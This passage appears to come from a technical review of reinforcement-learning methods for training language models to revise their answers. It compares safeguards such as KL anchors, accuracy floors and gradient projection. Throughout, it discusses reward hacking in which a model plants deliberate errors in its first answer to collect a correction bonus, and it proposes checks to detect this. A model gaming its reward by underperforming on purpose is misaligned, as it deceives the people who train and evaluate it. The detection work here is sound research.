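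To test this, Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on pairs of programs, the first written by Qwen and the second by Gemini. They overfitted the model to the training problems so that it would give two different answers. The fine-tuned model did not collapse, even with a penalty weight of 0.25, the value SCoRe uses for programming.

This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The fine-tuning also taught the model to make better revisions, so it probably earned more reward from the start, which could have prevented the collapse by itself. Llama-3.2-1B, which left 99% of its wrong answers unchanged, eventually collapsed even without the anchor. Cho and colleagues attribute this to all-or-nothing rewards, which give a weak model almost nothing to learn from. The same problem may have contributed to the Qwen collapse. A cleaner test would fine-tune Qwen to write Gemini's solution as both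 its first and second answers, which would raise its reward while keeping the two answers identical.

The explanation is also incomplete. If the anchor had held both answers in place, the KL divergence would have stayed low and the reward roughly where it started. Instead, the first answers moved far from the reference and the reward vanished, so the updates must have become unstable. The conflict between the reward and the penalty may have caused this instability.

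Small size alone doesn't cause the failure. Jiang and colleagues got ordinary results when they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with SCoRe on mathematics. Abbasloo and Cheng used a first-answer penalty of 0.1 on models with eight and nine billion parameters, and neither collapsed. Before using an anchor, a designer should measure how often the model's first and second answers are nearly identical. If they usually are, the designer should either train the model to give two different answers before adding the anchor or leave the anchor out.

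### A floor under first-answer accuracy

CoFiRe starts from turn-wise credit and adds protection that depends on whether answers are right. Lin and colleagues write the goal as

maximise J₀ + αJ_rev, subject to J₀ ≥ J_base − 0.10

J₀ is first-answer accuracy on the training questions, and J_rev is the average reward for revisions. J_base is the accuracy of a frozen copy of the pretrained model that answers the same questions directly. The constraint allows J₀ to fall at most 10 points below J_base. J_base was 57.9%, so J₀ must be at least about 48%.

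A multiplier, λ, enforces the floor. Training multiplies the first answer's advantage by 1 + λ, and after each batch it updates λ:

λ ← λ + 0.1 × (J_base − 0.10 − J₀)

The result can't go below 0 or above 5. Suppose J_base is 0.58 and first-answer accuracy has dropped to 0.43, which is 0.05 below the floor. Each update then adds 0.005 to λ. After 100 such updates λ is 0.5, and a right first answer counts one and a half times as much as before. If accuracy recovers to 0.55, λ falls by 0.007 per update and takes about 70 updates to return to zero.

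The floor reacts slowly because Lin and colleagues use moving averages in which each new batch counts for 1%. They average over batches because accuracy on a single batch of two questions is a poor estimate of the model's overall accuracy. Both averages start from the first batch, so its two questions still make up 37% of each average after 100 updates. A trainer who divides advantages by their standard deviation has to apply the factor 1 + λ after the division, which would otherwise cancel it.

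The floor may never have affected training. The finished method samples a question twice as often if the reference got it wrong, which lowers the reference's accuracy on the training mix to about 41% and the floor to about 31%. The starting model had already learned the procedure from examples, and its first answers beat the pretrained model's on all three test benchmarks. If their accuracy also stayed above the floor in training, λ stayed at zero and the first answer kept its ordinary weight.

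The reference also does not rise as the model improves, so a model could raise its first-answer accuracy by 15 points, lose the whole gain and still be above the floor. To keep such gains, a designer would have to measure the shortfall from the best checkpoint so far.

### Anchoring only verified answers

A floor on average accuracy does nothing for individual questions. CoFiRe adds a term that preserves particular right answers. Before training, Lin and colleagues store the reference model's answer to every question and check it against the label. If the stored answer is right, training adds a loss of

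−log p(stored option)

where p is the probability that the current model gives that option at the point where it writes the letter of its first answer. The loss is 0.51 when the probability is 60% and 0.11 when it is 90%. If the stored answer is wrong, the term is zero and the model is free to find a better one.

As Lin and colleagues say, this term never ties the model to a wrong answer. But they also apply a small KL penalty at the same letter on every question, which resists changes to right and wrong choices alike. Its weight is only 0.05, so it matters much less. A still weaker penalty, at 0.005, covers the tokens in which the model decides whether to look again and writes its revision.

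These methods rely on labels because the model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its first answer is right. Given a right first answer and a wrong one, each picked at random, the model states higher confidence in the right one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An anchor based on stated confidence would preserve many mistakes.

The verified anchor protects questions about short videos much more than questions about long ones. The stored answers were right on 73.9% of the short-video questions but only 15.3% of the long-video questions, so the anchor is inactive for most of the latter. It also applies only to the answer letter, so if the model's reasoning supports option B and the stored answer is C, the model is still trained to write C. This could raise accuracy while weakening the link between the model's reasoning and its answer.

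A verified anchor is also ordinary supervised training on correct options, so it may raise first-answer accuracy as well as keep it from falling. Applying the same loss to the correct option on every question would show whether it matters that the reference model selects the questions.

### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

CoFiRe's last safeguard deals with updates that improve the revision but worsen the first answer. In a model with two parameters, for example, the update that would most improve first answers might be p = (2, 0), and the one that would most improve revisions might be r = (−3, 3). Their sum, (−1, 3), moves the first parameter in the wrong direction for first answers.

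CoFiRe checks for a conflict with the dot product, here 2 × (−3) + 0 × 3 = −6. A negative result means that the two updates oppose each other. It then divides by the squared length of p, which is 4, to get ω = −1.5, and subtracts ωp from the revision's update:

(−3, 3) + 1.5 × (2, 0) = (0, 3)

CoFiRe keeps the part of the revision's update that doesn't affect first answers, and the total becomes (2, 3). If r had been (1, 3), the dot product would have been positive and CoFiRe would have left r unchanged. CoFiRe protects only the first answer, so the first answer's update can still harm the revision.

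Calculating both full updates for a model with seven billion parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lin and colleagues estimate ω from 16 small sets of parameters near the top of the network. They then multiply the first answer's loss by 1 − ω. In the example, this factor is 2.5, and 2.5 × (2, 0) + (−3, 3) is again (2, 3). In practice, the safeguard raises the weight on the first answer's loss, up to a limit of 11, whenever the two updates conflict on the sampled parameters.

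A small enough step with the exact correction provably improves the first-answer objective at least as fast as training without the revision would. The proof covers a single batch, exact gradients and plain gradient steps. The training runs use an estimate from a tiny share of the parameters and an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step, so the guarantee doesn't apply to them. The estimate can miss the conflict if it lies elsewhere in the network.

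### What each safeguard added

Lin and colleagues added the parts one at a time and tested each version on Video-MME. All figures are percentages except Δ, which is in points. The last column is final accuracy on the benchmark's long videos.

| Version | First answer | Final answer | Δ | Long videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward with fix bonus | 60.3 | 60.8 | +0.5 | 51.8 |
| + separate credit | 61.0 | 61.6 | +0.6 | 52.7 |
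| + verified anchor | 62.3 | 62.4 | +0.1 | 54.0 |
| + accuracy floor | 62.4 | 62.2 | −0.2 | 53.6 |
| + KL penalty at the answer letter | 62.3 | 62.3 | 0.0 | 54.1 |
| + unequal fix and break payments | 62.0 | 62.3 | +0.3 | 53.8 |
| + gradient protection | 63.2 | 63.4 | +0.2 | 55.8 |
| Full method without gradient protection | 63.5 | 64.0 | +0.5 | 55.8 |
| Full method | 64.2 | 64.5 | +0.3 | 57.3 |

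The full method also includes the weak KL penalty on later tokens and the extra sampling of questions that the reference got wrong.

The verified anchor and gradient protection produced the largest individual gains in first-answer accuracy, 1.3 and 1.2 points respectively. The floor had almost no effect, as expected if λ stayed at zero.

The full method also adds extra sampling of difficult questions and a KL penalty. Together, without gradient protection, these two additions raised first-answer accuracy from 62.0% to 63.5% and final accuracy from 62.3% to 64.0%, slightly more than gradient protection achieved from the same starting point. Much of this gain may come from the extra sampling, which isn't a way of protecting first answers. Lin and colleagues added both at once, so their results can't separate the effect of the sampling from that of the KL penalty.

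Δ would have been a poor measure of these models' quality. The full method has a smaller Δ than the baseline on all three benchmarks, even though its final accuracy is 3.4 to 4.0 points higher. Lin and colleagues treat the rise in Δ from 0.3 to 0.5 points when they remove gradient protection as a sign of erosion, but on a benchmark of 2,700 questions that rise is only about five answers, too few to support the conclusion.

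The model trained with the full method gave more accurate first answers than the baseline, whether or not it checked further. When it kept its first answer without checking, its accuracy was 3.0 points higher than the baseline's. When it fetched new frames, 49.8% of its first answers were right, compared with 37.2% for the baseline. The two models chose different questions to check, which may explain part of these differences.

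### How far the results carry

If two versions differ in correctness on 15% of the Video-MME questions, a gap of less than about 1.5 points could be due to the choice of questions. No single step produces a gap larger than that, but the total gain in first-answer accuracy is 3.9 points. Gains of 4.0 and 4.4 points on the other two benchmarks make it very unlikely that the overall improvement is due to the choice of questions.

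But all three results come from the same pair of training runs, so they don't rule out a lucky run. Most of the methods that Abbasloo and Cheng trained three times varied by half a point or less in average first-answer accuracy, but SCoRe on Gemma-2 9B varied by 3.7 points. If CoFiRe is as stable as most of those methods, its overall gain is real. The order of its parts would still be uncertain, because many of the steps are half a point or less.

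The verified anchor depends most on the multiple-choice format because it needs one place in the text where the model states its answer. A short numerical answer might offer something similar, but a program doesn't, because a correct program can take many forms and no single token determines whether it works. The floor and gradient protection need only a score for each answer, so a designer could use them for mathematics or code, though Lin and colleagues tested only one seven-billion-parameter model, on video questions.

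Revision is also unusually useful in their setting because the model can fetch new evidence. The model fixed about 26% of its errors when it had new frames, but only 6.2% when it re-examined the frames it already had, which is closer to intrinsic self-correction. When revision fixes so few errors, final accuracy depends almost entirely on the first answer, so protecting that answer matters more.

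### The simpler option of a larger fixed weight

A designer can also multiply r1 by a constant, w, though the effect depends on how training assigns credit. Under whole-trajectory credit, the total reward is w·r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1). The model earns w + 1 for being right both times and 1 + α for planting an error and then repairing it, so planting earns less than staying right once w exceeds α. But a genuine correction then earns less too, so the bonus no longer favours correcting over copying.

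Tang and colleagues found this trade-off in their chart-drawing experiments. In a run with a bonus, giving the first program half the weight of the revised one restored good first programs but left little useful revision. Only 2.2% of revisions improved the chart, and another 2.2% made it worse. The revised charts still scored only 0.5 points below those from the best recipe in the comparison, so the fixed weight did nearly as well on the final chart as a more complicated two-stage method.

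Even equal weight can cause trouble, as it did in CoCoS, where counting the first score as much as the second made training unstable.

*MusaCoder*, a model that writes programs for graphics processors, takes a fixed weight further. As *MusaCoder* (2026) explains, rewarding only the final or best attempt encourages weak first attempts that rely on later feedback. Its reward is instead

w × first score + (1 − w) × best score + a bonus for early success

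A program that fails to compile scores −1, and a correct one scores at least 1. With w = 0.7, and ignoring the bonuses for speed and early success, a correct first program earns 1, while one that fails to compile and is then corrected earns −0.7 + 0.3, or −0.4. The first attempt counts toward the best score and a good start isn't penalized, so a deliberate error never increases the reward. However, the model gets little training in revision, because *MusaCoder* applies the reward mainly to the first program's tokens, and a larger w brings training closer to ordinary single-answer training. This suits MusaCoder's purpose, since users will mostly rely on the first program.

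Abbasloo and Cheng also use a fixed weight, giving a full point for a right first answer. If the software can't read the first answer, the model loses all its other rewards and receives −0.75. This keeps the model from using a malformed first answer as an easy error to correct later. First-answer accuracy did not fall in their runs, but it rose under every other method too, so they treat this as a check that training had to pass and not as evidence for their method.

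With turn-wise credit, the revision has its own reward, so a larger w can't directly discourage correction. It gives the first answer more weight in the shared update, as λ and ω do in CoFiRe. None of the nine versions that Lin and colleagues tested uses a larger fixed weight, so their results don't show that an adaptive weight is better than a larger fixed one. The obvious comparison would be a run with the first answer's loss multiplied by two or three.

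### When each safeguard is worth adding

A good standard for judging first answers is a model trained from the same starting point, on the same questions, to answer only once. In SCoRe's tests, the two-answer model's first answers were 1.8 points less accurate than the single-answer model's. Tang and colleagues' single-answer model scored 84.3 on charts, while their finished two-answer model scored 83.5 on its first attempt and 84.8 on its second. Losses this small hardly justify complicated protection, and a floor set 10 points below a reference would not detect them.

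If first answers fall further behind, a larger fixed weight under turn-wise credit is the remedy that takes the fewest resources, since it needs no extra model or stored answers. The designer should raise the weight gradually and check whether fixes disappear.

A KL anchor is worth using for a short stage when a model needs to learn to revise and already gives two clearly different answers. It suits a model whose first answers are good. If the model still has a lot to learn about the task, a long anchored stage uses up training time that could improve its first answers.

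Verified anchoring makes sense if the starting model is right on a large share of the training questions and training is replacing those right answers with wrong ones. A designer can check for this by storing the right answers and retesting the model on those questions at intervals. The method needs one pass of the reference model over the training set and a clear point at which the model commits to its answer.

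Gradient protection is harder to justify without evidence of a conflict. The designer can check for one by logging the dot product of the two gradients on a few small sets of parameters during an ordinary run, without changing the updates. If it is rarely negative, there is little conflict to remove. If it is often negative and first answers are getting worse even with a larger fixed weight, gradient protection is worth trying despite the extra computation.

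The accuracy floor is mainly a safeguard for long runs that nobody is monitoring closely. To be useful, it should be set only a point or two below the best first-answer accuracy so far, and each update should use enough questions to detect a drop of that size.

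## Checking that errors are not planted

A sound reward design can still be implemented incorrectly. With α = 10, the model gains reward by planting errors once more than a tenth of the revision's reward reaches the first answer, and a wrong setting could let that much through unnoticed. A designer therefore needs to check the reward code, the training logs and the finished model. Some of these checks come from published work, and the others are proposals that follow from the incentive.

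| Stage | Check | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Score invented answers with the real reward code | Published for single answers; proposal for two |
| Before training | Inspect the advantages on first-answer tokens | Proposal |
| During training | Log each rate and each kind of failure separately | Published |
| During training | Compare first answers with a single-answer model at matched steps | Published |
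| After training | Look for new errors on questions the starting model reliably solved | Proposal |
| After training | Compare repair of the model's own errors with repair of another model's | Proposal |
| After training | Ask for one final answer, with no revision to follow | Proposal |

### Before training: scoring invented answers

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A-RSI*, tested the reward for a model that answers questions about images. The reward is 1 for a right answer, plus 0.1 for the required format, minus 0.3 if the response doesn't end normally with a boxed answer. They wrote seven responses to each of 1,000 training tasks and scored all 7,000 with the reward functions used in training. The responses included right and wrong answers, answers cut off by the length limit, answers without the required box, and a wrong answer followed by a right one.

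On every task, among responses that finished properly, right answers scored higher than wrong ones. Format and finishing together can change the reward by at most 0.4, so a response marked right always scores at least 0.6 higher than one marked wrong. But a wrong answer gets a higher reward if it follows the format and finishes, so the reward can rise without accuracy improving.

The guarantee also depends on the answer checker. Liu and colleagues tried to fool theirs with a larger set of responses, and it misjudged 220 of 16,000 cases. All the failures came from 110 multiple-choice questions, where the checker accepted a right option followed by unrelated text, or an answer that started with the right option and then hedged. A stricter checker judged every case correctly. When they used it to rescore 16,000 real responses from training, only one score changed, so the model had hardly exploited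 these errors.

For a model that answers twice, the invented set should cover all four outcomes, along with malformed and cut-off first answers followed by right revisions. Two of the rewards that Abbasloo and Cheng tried for Self-Disagreement, the standard one and the alternative with no penalty for rejecting a right challenge, show what this can reveal. Both train the first and final answers on a single total. The totals below follow from the published weights, assuming a break incurs both of the alternative reward's penalties.

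| Invented trajectory | Standard reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer, kept; wrong challenge rejected | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Wrong first answer, fixed; wrong challenge rejected | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Wrong first answer, fixed; right challenge accepted | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Right first answer, broken; wrong challenge accepted | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong first answer, kept; right challenge rejected | −0.5 | 0 |
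| Malformed first answer | −0.75 | −0.75 |

Under the standard reward, no outcome earns more than a right first answer that the model keeps, but under the alternative, a wrong first answer that the model fixes without help earns 0.8 more than that. During training, the challenge was right about 38% of the time when the first answer was wrong. At that rate, a planted error that the model always repairs would average about 2.2 under the alternative reward, compared with 1.9 for starting right. Planting errors would lose its advantage only if the challenge were right more than about 62% of the time, which may well happen on easy questions.

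The model trained on the alternative reward nevertheless got 231 of 327 first answers right, one fewer than the model trained on the standard reward. Each model was trained once, for 150 steps, so a longer run might have ended differently. Scoring invented trajectories can reveal an incentive without showing that a model will act on it.

An unreadable first answer (the malformed row) earns less than any other trajectory in the table, which confirms that the floor of −0.75 works as intended.

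With turn-wise credit, the total reward doesn't determine how training changes the first answer. The designer should instead run a made-up group of attempts through the training code and print the advantage on each first answer's tokens. In the earlier group of four attempts, with two right first answers and two wrong ones, both wrong first answers should get −1, including the one that the model later fixed. If the fixed one gets a higher value than the unfixed one, the code is crediting some of the revision's reward to the first answer. This test can find a mistake in the code, but it can't detect whether training on revisions harms first answers through shared parameters.

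### During training: what to log and compare

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, advises logging each component of the reward separately, along with unreadable answers and responses cut off by the length limit. Verma also records the version of the reward code so that old logs can still be interpreted after the code changes. For a two-answer model, the log should include first-answer accuracy, the fix rate ρ, the break rate δ, and format failures on each answer. Measuring these on a fixed set of held-out questions prevents changes in the training batches from looking like changes in the model.

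If the fix rate rises while first-answer accuracy falls, the model may be planting errors, because planted errors are easy to repair. The same pattern can appear when training accidentally damages first answers to easy questions, since those errors may be easy to repair too. The fix rate can also fall as a model improves, because its remaining errors are harder to repair.

Cut-off answers should be counted separately, because if the first answer runs out of space and the revision finishes the work, the software records a fix even though nothing needed correcting. Liu and colleagues compared models before and after training and found that unfinished responses can account for much of a measured gain. One model gained 4.40 points across eleven benchmarks, but the entire gain came from questions where at least one response had not finished. Questions on which both responses finished contributed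 −0.75 points. For another model, questions with two finished responses contributed 0.99 of a 1.63-point gain. Training also changes which responses finish, so this split doesn't measure how much reasoning improved. It would still show how many apparent fixes are only completions if it were applied to first and revised answers.

The designer also needs to compare first answers with those of the single-answer model, which got 61.8% right in the SCoRe experiments, against 60.0% for SCoRe's first answers. Abbasloo and Cheng compare most of their models at the same training step, because choosing each model's best step would mix the effect of the method with the effect of longer training. Matching steps isn't always enough, though, because SCoRe's first stage gives no reward for a right first answer. A fair comparison should also match the number of updates that do reward one. Any remaining gap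 measures how much two-answer training lowers first-answer accuracy, but doesn't identify the cause.

Small gaps may need many training runs. Verma gives the usual estimate for the number of runs per method:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / gap²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, and the formula gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 16 runs per method, a 3-point gap about 44, and a 2-point gap nearly 100. Many methods have a smaller σ. For SCoRe's first answers on Gemma-2 9B, σ was 3.7 points, and they trailed the single-answer model's by 4.1 points. Detecting a gap of that size would take about seven runs of each, allowing for the single-answer model's smaller variation, but Abbasloo and Cheng had three.

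Designers should not use the correction gain Δ, or any reward containing the bonus, to decide which saved version of the model to keep. Suppose one version improves from 70% right on first answers to 74% after revision, and another improves from 55% to 73%. The first version is more accurate on both answers, but the second has a larger Δ (18 points against 4) and, with α = 10, a higher average total reward (3.08 against 1.84). Lin and colleagues found that Δ misranked the models they trained.

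Verma saw a similar problem in a model that searches for information. The model was rewarded for correct answers, with bonuses for well-supported answers and efficient searching. The bonuses rose while the share of exactly right answers fell, and the total reward showed no sign of the decline. A better rule for two-answer models is to choose the version with the highest accuracy after revision, considering only those whose first answers are about as good as the single-answer model's.

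### The controls used for Self-Disagreement

Abbasloo and Cheng give a published example of such controls. They had seen degraded first answers in their own codebase, so they check every later version for the same exploit.

At matched steps, first-answer accuracy rose in the Self-Disagreement models, as it did under every other method. The models could still be planting errors if accuracy would otherwise have risen further. But on Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement's first answers were 1.5 points more accurate than the single-answer model's, so there is no sign of lost accuracy.

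Abbasloo and Cheng also measured how often the final answer repeated the challenger's. A model could appear to correct itself by giving a bad first answer and then adopting whatever the challenger proposed.

| What the reward covers | Final answers that repeat the challenger's |
|---|---|
| First answer only | 69.3% |
| Versions that pay for a right ruling on the challenge | 39.3–41.9% |
| Version with the ruling removed | 70.5% |

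Copying fell only when correct rulings were rewarded, which is evidence against the idea that the gains came from adopting the challenger's answer more often. But this control doesn't detect the simplest kind of planted error, in which a model that can already produce the right answer writes a wrong one first and then corrects it without copying. A low copying rate isn't always good either, because a model that rejected every challenge would also copy very little.

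The third control is the rate of format failures, which stayed below 2% except in SCoRe's runs on Gemma-2 9B. These figures are averages over whole training runs, so a late change might not show up in them. In a 250-step run, a failure rate of zero for the first 200 steps and 10% for the last 50 would average 2%. A plot of the rate over time would show such a change.

Abbasloo and Cheng acknowledge that the controls detect failures in only one direction. A model that rejects correct challenges would pass every control, so they penalize stubbornness and measure it separately.

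### After training: looking for avoidable errors

A good place to look for planted errors is among questions that the starting model reliably solved. Before training, the designer can sample many answers to each question and set aside the questions the model nearly always gets right. New errors on these questions after training are evidence of harm, because the model used to be able to answer them. Lin and colleagues recorded which questions their reference model got right, but they used the record for training, and they sampled only one answer per question, which is too few to show that the model solves it reliably.

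Selecting questions because the starting model answered them reliably can make it look as if training planted errors when it did not. Suppose the starting model has an 80% chance of solving each of 1,000 questions. It will get about 168 of them right eight times out of eight, by luck. If the designer calls those reliable and tests the unchanged model again, it will miss about a fifth of them. Liu and colleagues made a related mistake when they first concluded that another group's training method had harmed performance on questions the starting model already answered. They withdrew the claim after correcting for this effect, which left a change of +1.98 points. To avoid the problem, the designer can sample the starting model again on the selected questions and use the new accuracy as the baseline.

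New errors could be accidental damage or planted mistakes. To help tell them apart, the designer can compare how often the trained model repairs its own errors with how often it repairs a fixed collection of another model's errors. The collection should be chosen so that, before training, the model repairs the same share of it as of its own errors. If training has improved the model's skill at repair, both rates should rise. If only the rate on its own errors rises, those errors have probably become easier to repair.

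Matching the two sets question by question after training would make this test uninformative. A model that knows the answer to a question can usually repair any mistake on it, so it would repair both planted errors and the other model's errors at high rates.

The most direct test is to ask the model for a single final answer. If errors disappear when the model has no chance to revise, it could have avoided them. But leaving out the revision instruction isn't enough if the first prompt in training never mentioned revision. In Abbasloo and Cheng's version of SCoRe, for instance, the model first sees an ordinary question, so a learned habit of starting badly would carry over to single answers. The test prompt should therefore state that there will be no second attempt.

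Even then, a model may ignore an instruction it has never seen in training, so continued errors don't rule out planting. The test would be more reliable if the model were told during training whether a revision will follow, much as Chung and colleagues told their model how many attempts it had. But the model could then learn to plant errors only when it is told a revision will follow.

### An example with two models

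Suppose a test has 300 questions, and the starting model reliably solves 200 of them. Before training, it corrects 20% of its own errors and 20 of another model's 100 errors. The designer then trains a single-answer model and two-answer models A and B. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that neither A nor B changes a right answer to a wrong one.

| Result | Single-answer model | Model A | Model B |
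|---|---|---|---|
| Right first answers, of 300 | 227 | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong on the 200 reliably solved questions | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Fixed, of those 30 | – | 9 | 28 |
| Wrong on the other 100 questions | 68 | 70 | 70 |
| Fixed, of those 70 | – | 14 | 14 |
| Another model's errors fixed, of 100 | – | 22 | 22 |
| Wrong on the 200 when told there is no revision | 5 | 28 | 6 |

First-answer accuracy alone can't distinguish Model A from Model B. Both score 66.7%, nine points below the single-answer model, and they make the same number of new errors on questions that the starting model could solve.

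Model A repairs 23% of its own errors and 22% of the other model's, so its errors have not become noticeably easier to repair. It also gets 28 of the 200 reliable questions wrong when it expects no revision. This looks like erosion, in which training has damaged the model's ability to answer correctly the first time.

Model B repairs 42% of its own errors but still only 22% of the other model's. When told that it has only one chance to answer, it gets 24 more of the reliable questions right, so it could evidently have avoided most of its new errors. After revision it gets 80.7% right, five points more than the single-answer model, so a designer who looked only at final accuracy would probably choose it.

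These results still don't prove that model B learned to plant errors for the bonus, because a model that writes hasty first drafts because it can fix them later would produce similar numbers. Training another copy the same way but without the bonus would show whether the bonus caused the avoidable errors. Reading the first answers can also help. Short, careless working suggests haste, but if the working reaches the right result and the final answer is different, the error is much harder to explain as an accident.
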